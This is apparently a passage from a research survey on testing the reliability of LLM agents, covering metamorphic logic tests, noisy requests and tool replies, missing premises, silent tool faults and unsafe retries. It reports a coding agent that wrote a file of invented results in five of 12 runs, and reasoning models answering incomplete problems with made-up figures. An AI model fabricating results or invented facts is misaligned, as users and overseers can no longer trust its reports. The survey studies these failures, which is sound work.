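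LGMT stands for logic-grounded metamorphic testing. It rewrites a logical formula instead of a sentence. Each test case has a set of premises $\Gamma$ and a conclusion $q$, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises. One of the paper's examples goes like this:

1. The premises are "All social media applications have chat features or video features" and "TikTok is a social media application". The conclusion is "TikTok has chat features or video features".
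2. In first-order logic, the first premise is $\forall x\,(S(x) \to (C(x) \lor V(x)))$. It says that for every $x$, if $x$ is a social media application, then $x$ has chat features or video features.
3. By a law of logic, "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". The program applies this law and gets $\forall x\,(\neg S(x) \lor C(x) \lor V(x))$.
4. A language model puts the new formula into English as a statement about every application: it has chat or video features, or else it isn't a social media application.
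5. The model under test answers both versions. If its two answers differ, the program reports a violation.

The guarantee comes from step 3. If $\Gamma'$ is the rewritten set of premises, then

$$\Gamma \models q \iff \Gamma' \models q$$

where $\models$ means that the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. This has a proof, so nobody needs to compare the two versions and judge whether they mean the same. When a language model paraphrases a sentence directly, there is no such proof. LGMT still uses a language model in step 4, but the model only has to express a given formula in English, and a checker can compare its sentence with that formula.

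The 20 relations fall into four groups. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the answers differed, averaged over six models.

| What changes | Relations | Example | Answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula | 10 | "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B" | 24.8% |
| Names | 2 | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33.1% |
| The set of premises | 5 | Two premises change places | 16.3% |
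| The conclusion | 3 | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

Zhou and colleagues generated 76,298 pairs from three logic benchmarks and tested six models on a sample of 3,091: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek Chat, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner. Changes to names and conclusions produced the highest rates in all six. The result for names suggests that the models rely on what the words mean as well as on the form of the argument. This is a fault in a logic test, but an agent often needs its background knowledge. The changes to conclusions are unlike anything a customer would write. The rates are therefore better evidence about formal reasoning than about how often an airline assistant would misread a reworded request.

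The researchers sampled 360 of the 4,613 reported violations to estimate how many were false alarms. GPT-5.4 checked whether each rewritten test matched its formula and flagged 54 that might not. People then examined those 54 and found four translation errors. In one further case, the program had parsed the model's answer incorrectly. These five false alarms are about 1.4% of the sample, far below the roughly 40% that Cho and colleagues found with less formal rewordings. However, people checked only the flagged cases, so the audit would have missed any bad translation that GPT-5.4 overlooked among the other 306.

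Run-to-run variation could also cause false alarms. The researchers set the temperature to zero for four of the models, which should remove most of it. The providers of o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner don't allow this, and none of the 20 relations repeats a question unchanged to measure how much those models vary.

### Inconsistent answers and wrong answers

A model can give the same wrong answer to both versions of a question. The benchmarks behind LGMT came with correct answers, so Zhou and colleagues could count how often this happened. Their three measures together cover every pair:

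| Model | Both answers right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| o4-mini | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

A tester without an answer key could detect only the pairs in the middle column. For o4-mini, that tester would miss about half of the pairs with errors.

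Consistency alone is also a poor basis for ranking models, because a model can be consistently wrong. DeepSeek Reasoner was the least consistent of the six, but it gave the same wrong answer twice least often. Without the instruction to reason step by step, its answers differed on only 20.7% of pairs instead of 29.4%, but the share with the same wrong answer rose from 13.9% to 29.4%, and the share with two right answers fell from 56.7% to 49.9%. Similarly, an airline assistant that refused every cancellation would pass any test that only checked whether rewording the request changed the outcome.

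An answer key that covers only one wording of each question misses errors on equivalent wordings. GPT-5.2 scored 73.3% on the original questions, but for 16.5% of all pairs, it got the original right and the logically equivalent version wrong.

### Checking what the agent did

Gupta's ReliabilityBench compares agents' outcomes instead of their answers, by checking the database at the end of each run. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January for Bob. The database contains one flight for 500 and one for 300. The test passes if Bob has a confirmed reservation on the flight for 300.

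Someone could reword the request as "Bob has to be in Paris on 5 January. Get him there from London for as little as possible." The agent might make its tool calls in a different order and write a different reply, but the same check applies. As Gupta describes it, the check looks only for the cheaper reservation, so an agent that booked both flights would wrongly pass.

The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta, the sole author, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both of which are now old. Each model ran as two kinds of agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Reflexion also has the model review its own failures. There were three levels of rewording:

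- none;
- light, with synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions;
- medium, which added paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request.

Gemini passed 96.9% of its runs with the original wording and 88.1% with medium rewording, a difference of 14 runs out of 160 on the same 20 tasks. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each level of rewording combined several kinds of change, so the result does not show whether the agents struggled with paraphrases, irrelevant details or corrections.

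Gupta also made the tools fail. When roughly one tool call in six had a fault, ReAct's reliability fell by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. These counts include only reported faults, not silent ones.

In a separate experiment, Gupta ran the agents 80 times with each type of fault. They passed 79 runs with time-outs alone, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits, which are errors returned when an agent makes too many requests. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, 2.5 percentage points more than the mixture, but that difference is two runs, too few to support a ranking. Gupta also reports that some agents abandoned a task after a rate-limit error instead of trying again, which a developer could fix whatever the ranking.

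### Noise in requests and tool replies

Besides rewording their requests, real customers contradict themselves, change the subject and ask for exceptions. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of conversations between users and agents and identified five common kinds of noise in requests and five in tool replies. They illustrate these with an airline customer who asks how many suitcases she may bring, and whose correct record shows an economy ticket with one bag.

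| Where | Noise | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ambiguity | She no longer mentions her reservation |
| Request | Contradiction | She thinks that she can bring either one or three |
| Request | Redundancy | She asks the same thing twice |
| Request | Topic drift | She also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| Request | Boundary probing | She asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable |
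| Tool reply | Failed call | An error message says that the service is unavailable |
| Tool reply | Incomplete data | The cabin class is missing |
| Tool reply | Wrong data | The record shows first class and three bags |
| Tool reply | Misleading text | A note says that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool reply | Redundancy | The record includes log numbers and time zones |

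Some of these change the task. If a customer also asks about an extra suitcase, a reply that fully answered the original question would be incomplete. Comparing final states can still work, because none of the questions should alter the database.

To create the noise, the researchers gave a language model $G$ a set of instructions $\theta$ and let it rewrite requests and tool replies. They then searched for the instructions that did the most damage to a reference agent, for which they used o3, while leaving the task solvable:

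$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}(A_{\text{ref}}, G(x;\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}(G(x;\theta)) = 1$$

Here $x$ is the original request or tool reply, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is the loss in the reference agent's performance. The researchers used the same winning instructions for every model, which makes the comparison fair but also makes the noise harsher than usual. The results shouldn't be read as estimates of how agents perform in ordinary use.

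The solvability condition is also hard to meet when a tool returns wrong data. An agent that sees a record wrongly listing first class and three bags can find the mistake only if another call returns the true record.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, several of them with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They added the noise to a quarter of the tasks in $\tau^2$-Bench and in VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services such as deliveries. They also used 500 search questions that require facts from several documents, with noise only in the tool replies. Each model attempted each task four times. The table shows success rates on $\tau^2$-Bench for some models.

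| Model | No noise | Noisy requests | Noisy tool replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, not thinking | 71% | 64% | 48% |
| o3, thinking | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |

The researchers report an average fall in accuracy of 20.8%, which, judging from the individual scores, appears to be relative to the original score rather than in percentage points. On $\tau^2$-Bench, noisy tool replies lowered the score of every model in the table far more than noisy requests did. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that a model can often guess what an ambiguous customer meant but has no way of guessing what a reservation says. On VitaBench, the two kinds of noise had more similar effects. For example, GPT-5.2's score fell from 53% to 45% with either.

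Wang and colleagues also conclude that general reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They report that thinking models were less robust in most settings, and suggest that these models mistake noise for useful information and build elaborate arguments around it. Their main text gives no correlation coefficient, and their published scores only partly support the claim. Of the seven models run on $\tau^2$-Bench both with and without thinking, five kept a larger share of their score under noisy tool replies when thinking was on. Calculated from their scores across all the models, the correlation between the score without noise and the share kept under noisy tool replies is a moderate 0.5 or so. On the search questions, however, thinking models lost a larger share. A high score on a clean benchmark therefore does not guarantee robustness, but the data do not show that better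 reasoning fails to help against noise or makes models less robust.

In the paper's ranking of the ten kinds of noise, contradictions did the most damage among the noisy requests, and failed calls did the most among the noisy tool replies. The finding about contradictions is harder to trust than the one about failed calls, because in the online shopping breakdown every model scored lower with ambiguous requests than with contradictory ones. The detailed tables have other problems. One has identical rows for three different models, and others have a whole column of noisy scores that repeats the scores without noise. The airline figures appear to come from only 12 tasks.

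For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise near the start or the end. The researchers suggest that an agent midway through a task has gathered enough information to commit to a plan, so it accepts a bad reply as confirmation.

### Requests with something missing

Some requests cannot be answered as they stand. In the airline example, the customer who wanted to cancel her trip had not given her reservation number, and the agent had to ask for it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied the same situation with maths problems. If $\mathcal{F}(P, Q)$ is the set of valid answers to a question $Q$ given premises $P$, then removing a premise to get $P'$ creates a missing-premise problem when

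$$|\mathcal{F}(P, Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathcal{F}(P', Q)| \neq 1$$

The question had exactly one answer and now has none or several. For example, if James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he runs 540 metres a week. Without the sprint length, nobody can work out the total.

This reverses the usual metamorphic relation because the correct response should change. A model that answers 540 both times is consistent, but its second answer relies on a made-up figure of 60 metres.

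The researchers built four sets of unanswerable problems. They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, attached the wrong questions to 300 simple word problems, and removed a premise from 582 school-level problems and 58 competition problems. A response counted as an abstention if the model pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. GPT-4o judged the responses. These are results for the school-level problems:

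| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, premise missing | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which were not specially trained to reason, wrote slightly less when a premise was missing. The other three, all reasoning models, wrote about two to four times as much. For most of the reasoning models, the extra text did not lead to more abstentions. The exception was o1, which abstained more often than any of the non-reasoning models in this test, so a model that reasons at length can still abstain.

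The models usually detected that a question was incomplete. Fan and colleagues split each response into steps and used GPT-4o to look for any doubt about whether the question was solvable. Such doubt appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the incomplete school-level problems, on average at about the second step. The model then reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant and checked its guesses. Asked only for the value of $a$, it generated thousands of tokens and answered 2.

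The researchers think training causes reasoning models to write long responses to unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. Training rewards correct final answers but rarely rewards saying that a question has no answer, and it puts too little pressure on models to keep their responses short. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it did show that the habit spreads easily. After the researchers trained a small ordinary model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas, that model also wrote more and abstained less.

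All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, and it is still unclear whether newer reasoning models overthink incomplete problems. The newer studies of rewording and noise don't answer this. Some questions in LGMT have "unknown" as the correct answer, but its main results don't separate these from the rest or include how long the models reasoned. Wang and colleagues tested newer models on ambiguous requests, but those requests were still solvable, often because the agent could look up what the customer had left out.

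Unlike the models in Fan and colleagues' test, agents can also search a database for the missing fact, or ask the customer and wait for a reply. A useful test would therefore include requests where the fact is in the database, where only the customer knows it, and where nobody does. The right action is different in each case, and the length of the agent's reasoning would not show whether it had chosen correctly.

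## Tools that report errors and tools that return wrong values

An agent that looks up a missing fact still has to decide whether to trust the reply. This is easy when the tool reports an error and harder when it returns a wrong value without one. The main scores in AgentNoiseBench combine both kinds of fault, so they don't show how much harder the unreported ones are to handle.

### Four faults in the same tasks

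*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the two kinds of failure directly. Its 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools run as real programs that handle things such as files, share orders and travel bookings. In each trial, a layer of code between the agent and the tools either did nothing or injected one fault, once. The table shows the faults in the airline example and gives the results averaged over six models.

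| Fault | In the airline example | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The reservation record arrives intact | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Time-out | The look-up returns a time-out error | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | An error says that `get_reservation_details` is unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | The tool rejects `reservation_id` as an unknown argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
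| Wrong value | The record lacks a passenger, or shows a price 40% too high | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The first three are reported faults, and agents treated them as a problem in 91.3% of trials overall. The last is a silent fault, in which the layer changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. It altered only the reply, not the data behind the tool, so an agent that called the tool again would get the right value.

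The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan excluded the 226 in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool.

An agent that overlooks a fault needs a different repair from one that sees the fault and can't get round it. Kraishan therefore scored the stages separately:

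- **Noticing.** An LLM judge read one tool call, the reply and what the agent said next, then decided whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. The judge did not know whether the trial contained a fault.
- **Acting.** The agent's next action differed from the one that failed, either in the tool or in the arguments.
- **Recovering.** At the end, every recorded field of the environment matched a fault-free run of the same task by the same model.

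Kraishan labelled 92 of the same trials by hand and agreed with the judge on 86% of them.

The 26.8% in the first row is the false-alarm rate in trials where the tool call had really succeeded. If agents would have raised a false alarm in 26.8% of the wrong-value trials anyway, then the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in about 44% of the remaining trials ($32.0/73.2$). So 58.8% probably overstates how often agents spotted the error.

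Some of the errors may have been impossible to spot. An agent can tell that a fuel level is wrong if it exceeds the size of the tank, but a fare of $260 instead of $200 looks normal unless an earlier reply gave the right fare. The results combine both kinds of error, so even a perfect agent might have scored well below 100%. The gap between reported and silent faults is partly due to agents having less evidence of the silent ones.

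### Reasoning models noticed less and changed course more

Each pair consisted of a reasoning model and an "instruct" model from the same family. Instruct models answer more directly. The reasoning model's figure comes first in each cell.

| Family | Noticed | Changed next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
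| Qwen3 | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The difference in recovery was 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Most of this comes from Qwen3. The Claude difference in noticing was significant in the matched pairs, but not when Kraishan analysed all the Claude fault trials. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, and those calls never ran.

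Kraishan's measure of noticing may also have understated how often the reasoning models noticed problems, because it counts an agent as noticing only if it mentions the problem. A reasoning model might identify the bad reply in its private reasoning and then make a different call without mentioning it, which would produce the pattern in the table even if the model were just as attentive. Still, the reasoning models recovered no more often than their siblings, so the study doesn't support paying for one as protection against faulty tools.

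### Why 63.3% is the number to compare with

The recovery rate after a time-out was 59.6%, compared with a baseline of 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state. The difference of about four points is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The same is true of the renamed parameter and the wrong value. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

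The 63.3% figure also combines models with very different results. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, fault-free runs agreed 84.4% of the time, and the recovery rate in the matched fault trials was 68.3%. For DeepSeek-V3, fault-free runs agreed 41.7% of the time, and the recovery rate was 42.1%. DeepSeek-V3's fault-free runs already differed so much that this measure could hardly detect any harm from faults, so the similar rates do not show that the model is immune to them.

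It's less clear why the missing tool was so damaging. Kraishan says that each fault happens once and later calls work normally, but also explains the result by saying that no retry can restore a missing tool. If a second call would have worked, some agents gave up too early. Otherwise, some of the tasks may have been impossible.

Recovery also doesn't measure whether the agent told the user the right thing. If a silent fault changes a $200 fare to $260 and the agent only reads the fare out, the database still ends up correct, but the customer hears the wrong price. This is one reason wrong values could go unnoticed so often and still leave the recovery rate almost unchanged.

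Among trials with the same type of fault, agents had about 1.5 times the odds of recovering when they noticed the fault. This ratio fell to 1.3, and was no longer significant, when Kraishan also allowed for differences between models. Across all fault types, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. The two rates were nearly equal because agents almost always noticed a missing tool but seldom recovered from it, whereas they often overlooked wrong values that did little harm to the end state.

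Agents rarely got stuck repeating the exact same call. After a fault, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, but used identical arguments each time in fewer than 2%.

### The same wrong value at the same point

Kraishan's agents took different routes to the fault, so they had different information when they reached it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *RITE*. They recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows, for tasks such as recommending a product or suggesting a topic for a live video. They stopped each recording at a chosen value and made three versions of it, with either the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure at that point. Every model received the same recording up to that point and then continued on its own.

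In one example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions fan tokens that use blockchain technology. The profile tool should describe the user's interest as "local sports", but after an update it returns "blockchain". An agent that relies on that value will recommend the wrong things.

There were 167 such points and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Depending on the model, agents resolved 72–83% of the queries when the tool returned the correct value, 51–56% when it reported a failure, and only 28–40% when it returned a wrong value.

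Agents noticed 21–34% of the wrong values and 47–59% of the reported failures. Both ranges are far below Kraishan's figures, partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing a problem only if it also did something about it. Their main results include no false-alarm rate. Both studies found that agents notice reported failures more often than wrong values, and Zhang and colleagues found this in newer models and with the agent's history held constant.

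Wrong values roughly halved success in RITE but barely changed the end state in Kraishan's trials, because the two studies measured different things. In RITE, Zhang and colleagues wrote each query so that the answer would depend on the altered value, and they scored the answer. Kraishan altered whichever value the agent read and scored the end state of the database. RITE is therefore the better guide to what happens when a wrong value matters, while Kraishan's tasks show that many wrong values don't matter. Even in RITE, a language model judged that 21 of the 167 wrong values would not have changed the business outcome. For example, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both pass a 60-second threshold.

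Among agents that noticed a wrong value, 65.5% of those that called the tool again resolved the query, compared with 38.7% of those that did not. But agents called the tool again in only 147 of roughly 1,575 wrong-value runs. The second call returned the correct value in 87 of those cases. In the other 60 it returned something else, perhaps because the agent had used different arguments. Some agents then misused good evidence. One reconstructed the correct times of a set of comments, but changed its own definition of the "opening warm-up" period and picked the wrong comment.

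Agents noticed altered numbers most often, in 34% of cases, and categories that were too broad or too narrow least often, in 10%. With those categories, their success fell to 18% of its level with the correct value. An agent can spot an altered number if it conflicts with another number in the record, but it can recognize a wrong category such as "blockchain" only if it remembers what the user watches.

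Zhang and colleagues excluded out-of-date values, such as an old record of free seats on a flight, from the benchmark because the agent would have had no evidence that they were out of date. The benchmark therefore covers the silent faults that an agent has some chance of catching.

Asking agents to be more careful helped only a little. Kraishan added a line to the instructions of the two Claude models, telling them to check briefly after every tool call that the result was what they expected. The models noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it. Zhang and colleagues gave three models an extra step to consider whether each tool result needed checking before they used it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but they resolved only slightly more queries, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved no more. A separate step seems to change behaviour more than a sentence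 in the instructions does, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

Outsiders can't yet repeat the RITE experiments because the workflows come from a company's internal platform, and the researchers will release their code only if the company approves. Another language model, GLM-5, judged the answers.

### The choice of faults changes the score

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines fault robustness as

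$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the share of tasks that the agent completes when the tools work and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ is the share it completes with injected faults. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The definition doesn't fix the mixture of faults. The examples in the paper are time-outs, error responses and malformed responses, and an agent can recognise any of these without knowing what the right answer should be.

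RITE's results show what the choice can do. The last two columns apply the formula to its published success rates.

| Model | Correct value | Reported failure | Wrong value | $R_{\text{fault}}$, reported failures only | $R_{\text{fault}}$, wrong values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.5 looks more robust when the tester injects only reported failures. Claude Opus 4.8 looks very slightly more robust when the tester injects only wrong values, but that difference is well within chance and too small to justify ranking the models. With a mixture of the two, GPT-5.5 stays ahead until wrong values make up about 78% of the faults. A single robustness score built from reported failures would not have measured the effect of wrong values, the faults that hurt both models most.

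One way to choose a mixture is to look at what goes wrong in practice. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, did this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussions. Most were not about failures. The 13,824 failures that they could use break down as follows:

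| What the agent would see | Share |
|---|---|
| An error message | 71.2% |
| A well-formed but wrong result | 13.7% |
| No reply at all | 8.2% |
| A result of the wrong type or format | 4.0% |
| A late reply | 1.5% |
| A result with a small mistake | 1.4% |

About 15% of the failures were therefore results with a normal structure but wrong content. The true share could be higher, since people can't report errors they haven't noticed.

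Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such errors in 15 scientific databases and tools that agents can use through the ToolUniverse system. They compared documentation, web pages and programming interfaces to find likely problems, then tested them. They confirmed 91 silent failures by hand in 198 test cases. The results show what real silent failures look like, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose cases where they expected one. The most frequent problem was missing data. For instance, one database displayed an organism's name on its website but returned an empty field to the agent. In another typical case, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then describes them as "the records".

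Of the 91 failures, 77 arose in the tool's programming interface or the wrapper that connects it to the agent. Calling the tool again would return the same incomplete list. RITE always gives the agent a way to get the correct value, so it may make recovery look easier than it is with real tools. If the gap is permanent, the agent has to either use a second source or tell the user that the list may be incomplete.

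### How long a fault lasts, and whether size helps

Iannillo and colleagues used their breakdown to build MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults in roughly the same proportions. It also controls how long faults last. A permanent fault affects every later matching call, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. An agent should retry after a transient fault, but after a permanent one it has to find another tool or stop.

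In the bug reports, 91.3% of failures were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Developers tend to report faults they can reproduce, so these figures surely understate how often a tool fails once and then works. For this reason, the researchers call their mixture of failures a stress profile.

In practice the mixture was even more one-sided. Of 1,905 faults that occurred during the experiment, only nine were transient or intermittent. A permanent fault produces many events, because it returns with every call. The schedule for intermittent faults also behaved differently from its design. Take late replies. Let $a$ be the probability that the fault starts and $d$ the probability that it ends, on each call. The researchers set $d = 0.3$ and $a = 0.0975$ so that an intermittent fault would affect

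$$\frac{a}{a+d} = \frac{0.0975}{0.3975} \approx 25\%$$

of calls. In the finished program, the fault hit each call with probability $a$, or about 10%, and the program dropped it after 4.3 calls on average. An intermittent fault of this type therefore occurred about 0.4 times before it disappeared, and the other types occurred less often still. The experiment says a lot about permanent faults and almost nothing about the rest.

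The researchers ran two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in three harnesses on 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times in each of three conditions, making 1,350 runs, of which 450 had injected faults. An LLM judge scored task completion out of ten, and the average fell from 8.08 to 3.23 with faults. Most faults were permanent, so some tasks may have become impossible, and a low score doesn't always mean that the agent handled the fault badly. High scores could also mislead. In one run with faults, the agent did a series of unit conversions from memory instead of using the tool, and the judge gave it 9.3 for task completion.

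The paper's subtitle is *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*. With faults, the larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so a considerable effect in either direction is possible. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs with faults, and the smaller one finished 95.6%. The models ran on consumer hardware, and nearly all of the unfinished runs hit a time limit. The larger model also had more faults per run, so the gap in completion may have more to do with speed and exposure to faults than with judgement.

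RITE gives some independent support for the idea that size alone doesn't help much within a model family. The Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters kept 43%, 39% and 40% of their success when a tool returned a wrong value. The best models do have some advantage, as the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept 53% and 51%, more than any open model.

Iannillo and colleagues report evidence, which they call suggestive, that the harness matters more than the size of the model. Agents in LangChain lost the least, and agents in a harness that plans several calls at a time lost the most. But the agents in that second harness also encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 in LangChain, so they may have handled each fault just as well.

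### When a retry does the damage

In all of these tests, trying again is at worst a waste of time. It can be much worse when the tool changes something. Suppose that the airline's customer has agreed to buy a $300 ticket:

1. The agent calls `book_reservation`.
2. The airline's system charges her card and saves the booking.
3. The reply gets lost on the way back, and the harness gives the agent a time-out error.
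4. The agent can't tell whether the booking went through, because it would get the same error if the request had never arrived.
5. It calls `book_reservation` again, and the customer pays $600 for two tickets.

If the agent assumes that the first call worked, it may tell the user that she has a ticket when she doesn't. If it stops, she doesn't know whether she has one.

The standard remedy is to make the operation idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up a reservation is already idempotent, but buying a ticket isn't, so the harness sends a unique key with the purchase request to make it safe to repeat. The airline's system stores the key and doesn't charge the card again if it receives the same key.

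Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how far this remedy goes. The preprint, from November 2026, has a single author, who built the software that carries out the agent's actions as well as the system that receives them. Xu had the receiving system complete an action, then lost or delayed its reply. A separate record of what had really happened served as the oracle. These are the results on Linux, out of 100 trials per version:

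| Version of the software | Action repeated | Outcome left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Three simpler versions, each | 66 | 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 | 100 |
| Full version | 0 | 0 |

Reconciliation means checking the receiving system after a failure to see whether the action took effect. Without reconciliation, the keys still prevented every duplicate, but the software never determined whether the action had succeeded. In the airline example, the customer would pay only once, but the agent still couldn't tell her whether she had a ticket.

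Whether an action was among the 66 repeats depended on its type. The simpler versions repeated every new alert and every update to a support ticket. They never repeated a third type, which moved a case from one stage to the next, because the receiving system first checked that the case was still at the earlier stage. A cancellation tool could prevent repeats in the same way by rejecting a second request to cancel the same reservation.

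Because of this protection, the full version completed only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without a saved record of it, so when Xu made record saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

The large numbers of trials come from only 96 stored model responses, which Xu replayed from 24 cases. The simpler versions had no means of recovery, so their uncertainty was built into the design. No live model decided whether to retry, which matters because Kraishan observed that agents that kept calling the same tool almost always changed the arguments. Xu's key depends partly on the arguments, so if an agent retried a booking and split the payment differently, a harness might treat the retry as a new purchase and send a new key.

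### Telling the agent what to do about an error

A live model's decision to retry depends partly on how it receives the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It distinguished errors that should clear by themselves, errors the agent can fix by changing the call, and errors such as denied access, after which the agent should stop and tell the user.

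When an error of the first kind arrived as an ordinary tool reply, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then restated the error in a user message and added a sentence of advice for that kind of error. After this change, most of the models almost always made the right next move when they could retry or fix the error. Because the advice named the right move, this tests whether a model follows guidance rather than whether it can diagnose a fault.

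Even with the same wording, the note's effect could depend on its position. Without the note, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of hopeless errors. When the researchers replaced the failed call with the note, the model stopped after 2%. When they kept the failed call and added the note as a new user message, the model stopped every time. For most other models, the choice between these two versions made little difference.

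Woo and colleagues built the second version into the software that runs the models, with rules for recognising errors and choosing advice. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool failures, it raised success after reported errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The rules gave the right advice for only 30% of those errors and none for most of the others. The second version made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks. The researchers point out that a better decision at one step may not change the final state of a long task.

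They also gave a coding agent a task that needed data from a service that refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of invented results in five. The sample is small, with two Qwen3 models and six tasks, but inventing data is serious enough that the result is worth following up.

The advice for temporary errors is dangerous in the airline example. The rules usually class a time-out as temporary, and the model then gets a note that the same call should succeed on a retry. If the payment has already gone through, a model that follows this advice will pay twice. Woo and colleagues say the advice should apply only to tools that change nothing or are safe to repeat, but their software doesn't check which tools those are, and they did not measure side effects.

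Xu withheld replies after real actions but used no live models. Woo and colleagues did use them but didn't count repeated actions, so neither study shows how often an agent would charge a customer twice. To find out, a tester would have to let the payment go through, withhold the reply, and then count the charges in the payment system. A careful agent would look up the customer's reservations before trying again, but it would still buy a second ticket if the list was out of date and didn't include the new booking.

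## Problems that look familiar but need a different method

Retrying after a time-out usually works, but an agent that always does so may pay twice if the first payment has already gone through. A model can make a similar mistake in reasoning when it recognises a familiar kind of problem and uses the usual method, even though one detail calls for a different one. Rewording the problem can't expose this mistake, because the right answer stays the same. Researchers therefore change the problem itself and leave most of the wording alone.

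### Telling a model which method to use

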